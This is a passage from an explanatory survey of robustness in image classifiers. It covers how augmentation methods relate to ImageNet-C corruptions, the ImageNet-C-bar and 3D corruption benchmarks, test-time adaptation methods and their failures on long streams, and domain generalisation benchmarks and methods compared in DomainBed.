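Speckle noise obviously resembles the noise in ImageNet-C. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, looked for less obvious resemblances. In their opening example, averaging several slightly shifted copies of an image produces something like motion blur, even without a blur filter. AugMix can produce this effect. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, networks trained on blended geometric operations did much better than an ordinary network on motion-blurred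 images, while those trained on blended colour operations did no better.

The ResNet-50 scores fit this explanation. AugMix lowered the Corruption Error from 78 to 59 for motion blur and from 80 to 64 for zoom blur, but only from 66 to 65 for fog.

To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues took a network that had trained without special augmentation and used its last hidden layer, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\hat f(x)$. They described an image operation $t$ by the average change it causes in these numbers:

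$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Two operations are similar if they change the numbers in similar ways, even if their code has nothing in common. The researchers then drew a large sample $A$ of operations from an augmentation method $p_a$ and recorded how close the nearest one came to the average effect of a corruption $p_c$:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|.$$

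They called this the minimal sample distance. It uses the nearest operation rather than the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise.

They tested the measure on 512 augmentation schemes, one for every combination of AugMix's nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, schemes that came closer to the corruption tended to have lower error on it, with a rank correlation above 0.6. (A rank correlation of 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly.) Adding solarising to a scheme brought it closer to impulse noise, since both produce unexpectedly bright pixels, and lowered the error on impulse noise. It had little effect on the distance to motion blur. The measure worked poorly for brightness,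 possibly because brightness already varies a lot between ordinary images.

Modas and colleagues, who developed PRIME, made a similar comparison and drew a more favourable conclusion. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, made 100 altered versions of each, and measured the distance from each ImageNet-C corruption of a photograph to the closest altered version. The average distance, multiplied by 1,000, was 17.5 for AugMix and 7.7 for PRIME. They suggest that this closeness may explain PRIME's better score and present it as a sign that PRIME covers a wide range of distortions. They also show that mixing PRIME's colour operations produces images that look noisy, so a network can learn to handle noise even though the method never adds any.

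These results make ImageNet-C a poor test of whether PRIME would work on other corruptions. It could still work on them, since a method that produces a very wide range of images should come close to many of them.

### ImageNet-C-bar

Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, from corruptions as unlike the original 15 as possible. They started with 30 candidates, including warps, blurs, colour distortions, noise and patterns that hide part of the image, and used the same network features to select the ten furthest from ImageNet-C. They adjusted the strengths so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training made about as many errors on the new set as on the old one. They fixed this procedure before they saw how any augmentation method performed, so they could not pick corruptions to make a particular method look bad.

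The results below are plain error rates, not mCE. The last column gives each method's reduction in error on ImageNet-C-bar, compared with ordinary training, as a share of its reduction on ImageNet-C.

| Method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
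| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

AutoAugment applies simple image operations that a search procedure selected for accuracy on clean images. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a random square of each training image, and ANT trains on noise that a second program keeps adjusting to be as harmful as possible. Other teams trained the networks in the last three rows with somewhat different settings, so the shares for those methods are less exact.

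Every method still beats ordinary training on the new corruptions, but by less than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian and AugMix score almost the same on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is more than four points better on the new set. The methods with a wide variety of operations generally keep more than half of their improvement, and the two that rely on noise keep less. Stylized ImageNet is an exception that similarity to the test corruptions does not easily explain, because its repainted photographs look nothing like any of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this training mainly helps against disturbances of fine texture, which are rarer in the new set.

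The larger errors on ImageNet-C-bar do not simply reflect a harder test. Of five other networks tested, whose robustness comes mainly from their design or from extra training data, three did better on the new set than on ImageNet-C, and two did worse by about one point or less.

The average on ImageNet-C-bar makes the improvements look more general than they are. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowers error by an average of 9.4 points across the ten new corruptions, but about 85% of that reduction comes from three of them: blue noise, a single-frequency pattern and concentric waves. On inverse sparkles, error falls by only 2.4 points, from 76.7% to 74.3%, and on sparkles it rises slightly. The researchers acknowledge that blue noise may not belong in the set, because it is conceptually close to impulse noise. If you leave out blue noise and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian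 have error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% of ordinary training.

A different selection of ten corruptions could therefore have produced quite different results. Mintun and colleagues compare this with ordinary machine learning, where a test set needs many examples that are separate from the training data. ImageNet-C contains 3.75 million images but only 15 corruptions, so it provides only 15 examples for measuring how well a network handles new corruptions. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning do not solve this, because each is closely related to some of the 15. Mintun and colleagues recommend using one group of corruptions for development and a clearly dissimilar group for the final test.

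A single augmentation can protect a network against many complicated corruptions that look similar to it. Adding unrelated augmentations usually does little harm, as long as the mixture still includes one similar to the corruption. A method that uses a broad range of augmentations is therefore more likely to include one similar to a new corruption.

### Corruptions that depend on depth

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar both treat a photograph as a flat picture. In a real scene, fog is thicker in front of a distant hill than in front of a nearby car, and a camera that is moving sideways blurs near objects more than far ones. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, designed 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance of each part of the scene from the camera. Their fog follows a standard optical formula:

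$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}.$$

At pixel $x$, $R$ is the clean image, $A$ is the light scattered by the fog, $d$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ is the thickness of the fog. The factor $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. If half of the light from an object ten metres away gets through, only a quarter gets through from twenty metres.

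ImageNet's photographs have no depth data, so Kar and colleagues estimated depth with MiDaS, a network that predicts it from a single image. The resulting blur and fog are plausible, but errors in the estimated depth put them in the wrong place. The ImageNet version, ImageNet-3DCC, has 12 corruptions. A few, including fog and motion blur, closely resemble corruptions in ImageNet-C, so it is a less severe test of performance on new corruptions than ImageNet-C-bar.

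Yang and colleagues used all three benchmarks in 2026 to test Suppress and Diversify, a method that changes the network's filters instead of its training images. During the first few rounds of training, it compares the output of the filters in the network's first stage on clean and corrupted copies of the same images. It keeps the half of the filters whose output changes least and replaces the rest with shuffled and flipped copies of the ones it kept. Training then continues as usual, and the method adds almost no computation.

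| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-C-bar mCE | ImageNet-3DCC mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| With Suppress and Diversify | 74.5% | 72.4 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| Modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 |
| Modern recipe with Suppress and Diversify | 79.5% | 61.5 | 65.0 | 60.9 |

Suppress and Diversify helps on all three sets, but mostly on ImageNet-C. Across the 11 combinations of network and training method in the main comparison, it lowers the mCE by an average of 3.7 points on ImageNet-C, 1.7 on ImageNet-3DCC and 1.1 on ImageNet-C-bar. Four combinations, including the one with AugMix, get slightly worse on ImageNet-C-bar, and eight lose clean accuracy. None of the ResNet-50 results in the table is close to the 51.3 that DeepAugment and PRIME reached in 2021, although Suppress and Diversify is meant to be added to other methods,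 not to replace them.

The modern recipe is the stronger evidence that general progress is possible. It lowers ResNet-50's mCE by 10.2 points on ImageNet-C, 13.3 on ImageNet-C-bar and 10.9 on ImageNet-3DCC, and raises clean accuracy by five points. Part of this improvement must come from the higher clean accuracy, which lowers the mCE on any corruption. Clean accuracy explains less of the improvement from mixup, which trains on blends of two photographs and their labels. The mixup results also appear to be for ResNet-50, judging by their clean accuracy. If so, mixup raises clean accuracy by only one point but lowers the mCE by 5.0, 8.0 and 3.1 points on the three sets. In the same comparison, AugMix lowers it by 3.9, 4.6 and 2.9 points, helping at least as much on ImageNet-C-bar as on ImageNet-C.

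## What changes when a model may adapt to the test images?

The scores so far come from models that classify each image separately, with fixed parameters. Test-time adaptation lets a model adjust itself using the unlabelled test images, before or while it classifies them. On ImageNet-C, this lowers the mCE of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.7 to as little as 50.5 without changing its training, slightly better than the 51.3 of DeepAugment and PRIME.

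Scores with and without adaptation come from different tests. Normally the model gets one foggy photograph and has to recognise the object in it. With adaptation it gets a batch of photographs, all with fog of the same strength, and can measure what they have in common. It never sees the labels, but it benefits from someone having sorted the images by type of damage.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) argue in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that letting a model adapt to the test images is closer to many real uses. A hospital scanner or a factory camera with a dirty lens produces the same damage in image after image. Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting adapted scores next to the usual one, and adapted models now have their own leaderboard.

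### Correcting the normalisation statistics

ResNet-50, like most convolutional networks of its time, contains batch-normalisation layers. Each filter in the network produces a map of numbers called activations. A batch-normalisation layer takes each activation $z$, subtracts a mean $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

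After training, the network normally uses a stored $\mu$ and $\sigma$ computed from the training images. These values no longer fit when the images are corrupted. For example, fog weakens edges, so a filter that detects edges produces lower numbers than the later layers were trained on.

Schneider and colleagues replace the stored statistics with a weighted mix:

$$\bar\mu=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2,\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+N}.$$

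Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the mean and variance from training, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are those of a test batch of $n$ images, and $w$ is the weight of that batch. The training statistics count as if they came from $N$ images. With $N=16$ and eight test images, they get two thirds of the weight.

Adapting to even one test image lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. Eight images lowered it to 65.0, and all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity lowered it to 62.2. Mixing in the training statistics matters most for small batches. Without them, it took about eight images just to overtake the unadapted network. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, independently found a similar improvement, with about 32 images raising ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%.

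Because none of this changes the network's filters, Schneider and colleagues infer that the corrupted images still contain the features the network relies on, and that much of the lost accuracy comes from later layers receiving those features at the wrong scale.

Adaptation can also reverse the order of two models. ANT, which trains on adversarially adjusted noise, beats AugMix without adaptation, with an mCE of 63.4 against 65.3, but AugMix does better when both adapt, with 51.0 against 53.6. The large network pretrained on Instagram images barely improves with adaptation, from 51.7 to 51.6, and an even larger version gets worse, from 45.7 to 47.3.

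### Learning from the model's own predictions

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went further and kept training the network on the test images. Without labels they needed something else to minimise, and they chose the entropy of the predictions:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. Entropy is high when the model is unsure. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99–1 prediction has 0.06. Wang and colleagues had found that confident predictions were more often correct and that stronger corruption raised entropy, so they expected that lowering entropy would also lower error.

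Tent handles each batch of 64 images as follows:

1. It computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the batch.
2. It predicts a label for each image.
3. It works out how the entropy depends on every $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in the network, and changes them slightly to reduce it. The change takes effect from the next batch.

Tent updates only the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. When Wang and colleagues let it update all the parameters, it never did better than the unadapted network. With its usual settings, Tent reduced the average error on ImageNet-C to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for correcting only the normalisation statistics.

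Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, compared this with pseudo-labelling. A "teacher" copy of the network labels each test image with its most likely class $i$, and a "student" copy trains on these labels. Many of them are wrong, because an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies about 61% of the images in ImageNet-C. The usual training loss, $-\log p(i)$, becomes very large when the student gives the teacher's label a low probability, even if the student is right to do so. Rusak and colleagues used a more forgiving loss,

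$$\ell=\frac{1-p(i)^q}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the usual loss. At $q=1$ it is $1-p(i)$. If the student gives the teacher's label a probability of 1%, the usual loss is 4.6, while the loss at $q=1$ is 0.99, so a wrong label harms training less.

| Adaptation of an ordinary ResNet-50 | mCE |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7 |
| Normalisation statistics only | 62.2 |
| Tent with its original settings | 53.5 |
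| Entropy minimisation, retuned | 51.6 |
| Robust pseudo-labels | 50.5 |

The two entropy results use the same objective, but the procedures differ. Wang and colleagues made one pass through the test images with one learning rate. Rusak and colleagues used ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions to choose the learning rate and the number of passes, so their networks could go through the same test images several times before giving final answers. A system responding to a live camera can't do this. Too many passes made both methods collapse.

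Adaptation helps models trained with data augmentation, but it helps ordinarily trained models more. With robust pseudo-labels, DeepAugment with AugMix goes from 53.6 to 41.7, and its advantage over ordinary training shrinks from 23.1 points to 8.8.

Self-learning also makes a network overconfident. The average gap between ResNet-50's confidence and its accuracy rose from 2.3 to 10.6 percentage points on ImageNet-C, and reached 18.7 points at severity level 5. Accuracy on clean photographs also fell, from an average of 74.2% to 69.8% after robust pseudo-labelling on level 5 images, even with the normalisation statistics set correctly for clean images.

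### What the test batches have in common

In the standard adapted evaluation, the network adapts separately to each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, so every image in a batch has the same kind of damage. Schneider and colleagues also tested adaptation with all the corruptions and severities shuffled together. Correcting the normalisation statistics cut ResNet-50's error from about 61% to 49% on the sorted images, but only from 61.1% to 60.9% on the shuffled ones. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image, had an error of 57.3% on the shuffled images without any adaptation.

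This makes sense, because an average over foggy, noisy and blurred images describes none of them. Rusak and colleagues saw a similar pattern outside ImageNet-C. Self-learning helped with tissue slides when all the test slides came from a single new hospital, but not with cell images or satellite photographs that mixed several domains.

Batch size matters for entropy minimisation too. For a single image, the easiest way to reduce entropy is to raise the probability of whichever class already looks most likely, even if it is wrong. Tent avoids this by applying the same changes to a whole batch, which means it can't adapt to one image at a time, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

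The classes also need to be balanced. ImageNet-C has 50 images per class, so a shuffled batch of 64 contains about 62 classes on average. If the images arrived in class order, the same batch would contain only two or three. The batch mean would then partly reflect the features of, say, spaniels, and subtracting it would remove some of what identifies a spaniel. In their survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out that the same kinds of object dominate consecutive frames from a car's camera for long stretches. Such imbalance biases the normalisation statistics and can make entropy minimisation overfit to the classes in view.

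Self-learning also depends on how good the first predictions are. On infographics, it raised the error of EfficientNet-L2, a very large network, from 77.9% to 94.3%. Rusak and colleagues suspect that poor pseudo-labels were the cause. But two versions of ResNet-50 started with even higher error on the same images and each improved by about five points, so low initial accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

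### Continuously Changing Corruptions

A deployed model would have to keep adapting as conditions change, for example from rain to fog, without anyone restarting it. Researchers first tested this by joining the 15 corruptions at severity level 5 into a single stream of 750,000 images. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) considered this stream too short and too uneven in difficulty, so in *RDumb* they built a longer one called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC).

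Each image in CCC has two corruptions, one applied after the other, with severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. To find out how hard each combination is, Press and colleagues ran an unadapted ResNet-50 on 5,000 images for every pair of corruptions and severities, more than 463 million images in all. They then set the unadapted network's target accuracy at 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) or 2% (Hard).

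A stream might start with pure motion blur and move towards pure Gaussian noise. At each step, the program either weakens the blur or strengthens the noise by 0.25, whichever keeps the expected accuracy closer to the target. It then draws 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 ImageNet photographs, depending on the chosen speed, and crops and flips them at random before corrupting them. Once the blur is gone, a third corruption starts to replace the noise. Each difficulty has nine runs of 7.5 million images each.

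The table gives the average accuracy of ResNet-50, so higher is better.

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Normalisation statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Robust pseudo-labels | 21.8% | 7.5% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
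| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA minimises entropy but skips uncertain images and images whose predictions resemble earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving far from the original parameters. CoTTA uses a teacher model and a student model, and restores 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step.

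Robust pseudo-labelling, the best method in the earlier mCE table, is far worse than no adaptation on all three CCC streams. CoTTA and ETA look safe on the shorter stream but fail on the longer one. Two other methods that Press and colleagues tested, SLR and CPL, also did worse than the unadapted network. EATA avoided this with ResNet-50 but not with a vision transformer, where its accuracy on CCC-Medium was 38.5%, against 42.0% without adaptation. Correcting the normalisation statistics beat the unadapted ResNet-50 on every stream. This method recomputes the statistics for each batch, so its errors can't build up.

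Methods that minimise entropy can fail this way because a network can be confident and wrong. For example, if a network assigns every image to the same class with complete certainty, its predictions have zero entropy. Press and colleagues looked for a warning sign and found that the adapted weights keep growing, but they grow sharply only after accuracy has collapsed.

Their own method, RDumb, runs ETA but restores the network's original parameters every 1,000 batches. Resetting loses little accuracy, because ETA needs only about 200 batches to reach its best accuracy on a new corruption, and declines more slowly after that. RDumb had the best average accuracy in every column of the table, but it can still do worse than no adaptation. On CCC-Hard, the accuracy of a Swin transformer (another type of vision transformer) fell from 9.3% without adaptation to 8.0% with RDumb.

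*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that no single interval is likely to suit every stream. The interval mattered little in Press and colleagues' tests, but those used only four corruptions. Accuracy was 46.0% with resets every 500 batches and 46.4% with resets every 2,000. The 2026 paper also reports the long-stream problem on artistic renderings and on drawings and paintings, and examines newer teacher-student methods that should in theory prevent it.

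### Current methods and their cost

Many newer methods are still tested under easier conditions than CCC. According to Maharana and colleagues, the most widely used protocol presents the corruptions in a fixed order, with the same number of images for each and abrupt switches between them. On ImageNet-C this usually means 5,000 images per corruption, or 75,000 in total, a hundredth of one CCC run. ETA's collapse did not show up even in 750,000 images, so a good result on 75,000 images is weak evidence that a method is stable.

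The survey also describes harder streams, in which conditions return at irregular intervals, batches mix several corruptions, or one class dominates. When conditions change rapidly, the model gets too few images of each one to adapt, overwrites what it learned earlier, and makes adjustments for one condition that lower its accuracy on the next. CCC tests little of this because its conditions change slowly and its images are not grouped by class.

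Adaptation has also been less effective on CLIP. In *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*, Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026) report that a CLIP-type model averaged 24.5% accuracy on ImageNet-C without adaptation and 25.2% with Tent. Tent raised accuracy on contrast from 17.3% to 22.5%, but more than halved it on Gaussian noise, from 11.1% to 5.2%. Their own method, SubTTA, reached an average of 32.2%. It brings the image features closer to the features of the class captions and discards the parts of the image features that the captions can't express, before applying ordinary adaptation. Their results are for each corruption separately, so they don't show how SubTTA would perform on a mixed stream.

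The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Correcting the normalisation statistics takes only the usual pass through the network. Tent adds a backward pass to compute the changes to $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which needs extra memory. Teacher-student methods also run a second copy of the network, and MEMO processes several altered copies of each test image. Some recent methods, such as FOA, avoid the backward pass, which matters for phones and other small devices. The mCE doesn't measure computation or memory, so the 12-point difference between 62.2 and 50.5 doesn't reflect the extra computation needed to train on the test images.

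## How do domain generalisation benchmarks work, and which methods beat plain training?

Domain generalisation benchmarks let a method train only on labelled images from domains other than the test domain, without even the unlabelled test images that test-time adaptation needs. The baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training on all the images together, as if they came from one source. In a comparison of 58,000 trained models published in 2021, thirteen specialised methods did little or no better than ERM. The clearest improvements since then have come from averaging a network's parameters and from better pretraining, neither of which uses information about domains.

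### The formal problem

Suppose there are $m$ training domains. Domain $d$ has its own probability distribution $P_d$ over images and labels, and supplies $n_d$ labelled examples, making $N$ in total. ERM looks for the classifier $f$ with the lowest average loss over all of them:

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d}\ell\big(f(x_i^d),y_i^d\big).$$

The aim is a low loss on a new distribution $P_{m+1}$, which does not appear in this formula. Every method therefore has to assume that something stays the same across all the domains, including the new one. ERM assumes that the pooled training images resemble the test images. Specialised methods usually compare the training domains and assume that whatever stays constant among them will also hold in the test domain, which no one can check in advance.

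### Leave-one-domain-out testing on PACS

*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) introduced PACS, the best known benchmark of this kind. The name stands for photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. According to *Discriminative Domain-Invariant Adversarial Network for Deep Domain Generalization* (2021), PACS has 9,991 images in seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person.

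Researchers train a model on three of the four domains and test it on the fourth. They repeat this until each domain has been the test domain once. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 trained with ERM.

| Training domains | Test domain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photo, cartoon, sketch | Art painting | 84.7% |
| Photo, art painting, sketch | Cartoon | 80.8% |
| Art painting, cartoon, sketch | Photo | 97.2% |
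| Photo, art painting, cartoon | Sketch | 79.3% |
| | **Average** | **85.5%** |

The 85.5% is an average over four networks, each trained on a different set of data. The photo result is so high partly because the ResNet-50 had already trained on ImageNet's photographs, and only its later training on PACS left photographs out.

Four other benchmarks use the same procedure. The number of classes comes from *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025).

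| Benchmark | Domains | Classes | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | photographs from four older datasets: VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09 | 5 | 77.5% |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product pictures without a background, ordinary photographs | 65 | 66.5% |
| TerraIncognita | wild animals, photographed by motion-triggered cameras at four locations | 10 | 46.1% |
| DomainNet | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 345 | 40.9% |

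Accuracies are hard to compare across benchmarks. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time on VLCS but only 0.3% on DomainNet. Even so, papers usually average the accuracies into one number.

### Invariant features: IRM

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cows from camels. In its training images, most cows stand on grass and most camels stand in deserts, so it can achieve a low error by labelling green landscapes "cow". It then fails on a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one training domain and 90% in another, the link between grass and cows varies across domains, while the shape of a cow stays the same. Plain training (ERM) can't use this variation because it pools the images from all the domains.

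Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every domain. Solving this exactly would require one optimisation inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{d=1}^{m}\Big[R_d(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R_d(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole classifier, $R_d$ is its average loss in domain $d$, and $w$ is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the classifier's output. The gradient $\nabla$ measures how fast the loss in a domain would change if $w$ moved away from 1. The penalty is above zero if a larger or smaller $w$ would lower the loss in some domain. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, and with $\lambda=0$ the method is ERM.

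A small numerical example from the paper shows what IRM is meant to avoid. A quantity $x_1$ helps to cause $y$, which in turn causes $x_2$:

$$y=x_1+\text{noise of variance }\sigma^2,\qquad x_2=y+\text{noise of variance }1.$$

The best linear prediction of $y$ from $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives $x_1$ a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $x_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. The weights are 0.09 and 0.91 in a domain with $\sigma^2=10$, and 0.05 and 0.95 in one with $\sigma^2=20$. ERM would rely almost entirely on $x_2$, so its predictions could be very wrong in a domain where something else changes $x_2$. A prediction from $x_1$ alone is less accurate in the training domains, but its best weight is 1 in both, and it still works if $x_2$ changes.

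### Distribution alignment: CORAL

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, makes the network's features statistically similar in different domains. *Deep CORAL* (2016) developed it for domain adaptation, which allows the use of unlabelled test images. For domain generalisation, researchers apply it to pairs of training domains. With the loss as *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) writes it, the objective for two domains $a$ and $b$ is

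$$\min_{\theta}\ R_a(\theta)+R_b(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{4k^2}\,\|C_a-C_b\|_F^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $k$ is the number of features. The covariance matrices $C_a$ and $C_b$ record how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. The last term adds up the squared differences between the two matrices, entry by entry. Common implementations also match the average of each feature.

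*Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that two sets of features can have the same averages and covariances and still differ in other ways. Arjovsky and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the features sometimes ought to differ. If one domain has many more cows than another, a feature that detects cows should be active more often there, and forcing it to have the same distribution in both domains would make it less useful.

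### Worst-group training: Group DRO

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average loss with the loss in the worst training domain:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{d}\ R_d(\theta).$$

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) found that training to minimise the loss on the worst group does not help a large network with ordinary settings. Such a network can fit its training data perfectly, so its training loss falls to nearly zero in every group, even if it does badly on new examples from the worst one. Stronger regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

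Those tests used groups already in the training data, whereas in domain generalisation the test domain may have little in common with the hardest training domain. Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, under some technical conditions, a solution to the worst-domain problem is a candidate solution for some weighted average of the domain losses. In their numerical example, reweighting the domains would not stop the prediction from depending on $x_2$.

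### Weight averaging: SWAD

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, change how training ends. The method's full name is Stochastic Weight Averaging Densely. It trains a network with ERM and averages the parameters $\theta_t$ from every step between a start $s$ and an end $e$:

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{e-s+1}\sum_{t=s}^{e}\theta_t.$$

SWAD starts averaging the model's weights when the loss on held-out images from the training domains stops falling, and ends when that loss has clearly begun to rise. It doesn't need labels for which domain each image came from.

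SWAD is designed to find a flat minimum, where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. Cha and colleagues expect a flat minimum to suffer less when a new domain changes the loss. They prove that, with high probability, the loss in the test domain is at most the sum of three terms: the worst training loss within a small distance of the chosen parameters, a measure of how far the training domains are from the test domain, and a term that depends on the amount of data. A flat minimum lowers only the first term, so the bound gives little information about how well SWAD will do if the test domain is very different.

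### The DomainBed comparison

Before 2020, researchers tested methods like these with different networks, data augmentation and amounts of tuning, so the published scores were not comparable. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test program called DomainBed and compared nine algorithms by training 45,900 networks. The final version, from 2021, covers 14 algorithms, including ERM, and 58,000 models.

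It covers seven datasets, including the five above and two based on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In Rotated MNIST, each domain shows the digits at a different angle. In Colored MNIST, the digits are coloured, and the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. The algorithms include IRM, CORAL, Group DRO, DANN, Mixup and MLDG. DANN removes features that a second network can use to identify the domain, Mixup blends images from different domains, and MLDG treats some of the training domains as test domains during training.

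For each algorithm and hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proceeded as follows:

1. They drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate or $\lambda$ that someone must choose before training.
2. They trained one model with each combination, using 80% of the images in each training domain. For all datasets except the MNIST ones, this meant fine-tuning a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with the same standard data augmentation for every algorithm.
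3. They chose one of the 20 models by a fixed rule.
4. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, to measure how much luck affected the results.

### Three ways of choosing a model

Step 3 is harder than it looks. In ordinary machine learning, you keep back some images that resemble the test images and choose the model that does best on them. In domain generalisation no such images are available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules, which work like this when sketches are the hidden domain in PACS:

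- **Training-domain validation** uses the other 20% of the photographs, paintings and cartoons, and picks the model that is most accurate on them.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** hides a second domain. For each combination of hyperparameters, it trains on two of the three training domains, tests on the third, and averages the results over all three choices. The winning combination then gets a final training run on all three domains.
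- **Test-domain validation** picks the model that is most accurate on a set of labelled sketches.

Test-domain validation contradicts the premise that no data from the test domain exist during development. Anyone who had labelled sketches could add them to the training set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this validation method an "oracle" and reject it as a valid way to benchmark. They allowed only one check per combination, at the end of training, because unlimited checks would let a researcher keep adjusting the model until it fitted the sketches.

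The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for six of the algorithms. SagNet reduces a network's reliance on image style.

| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| SagNet | 67.2% | 63.6% | 68.7% |
| Mixup | 66.7% | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
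| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

Choosing the model with test-domain data adds 2.1 points to ERM's score. The gain is much larger on TerraIncognita, where ERM rises from 46.1% to 53.0%. With training-domain validation, the best specialised method beats ERM by only 0.9 points. A paper that tuned its own method on the test domain and ERM on the training domains could therefore report a clear improvement where there was none.

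Colored MNIST shows why the choice of validation data matters. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, a 2022 paper by Galstyan and others, notes that most specialised methods beat ERM on toy problems like this one. In DomainBed, IRM clearly beats ERM on Colored MNIST only with test-domain validation, scoring 67.7% against 57.8%. With training-domain validation, the scores are 52.0% and 51.5%. Colour is a useful clue in the training domains, so validating on images held back from those domains favours models that rely on it.

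### How strong is the ERM result?

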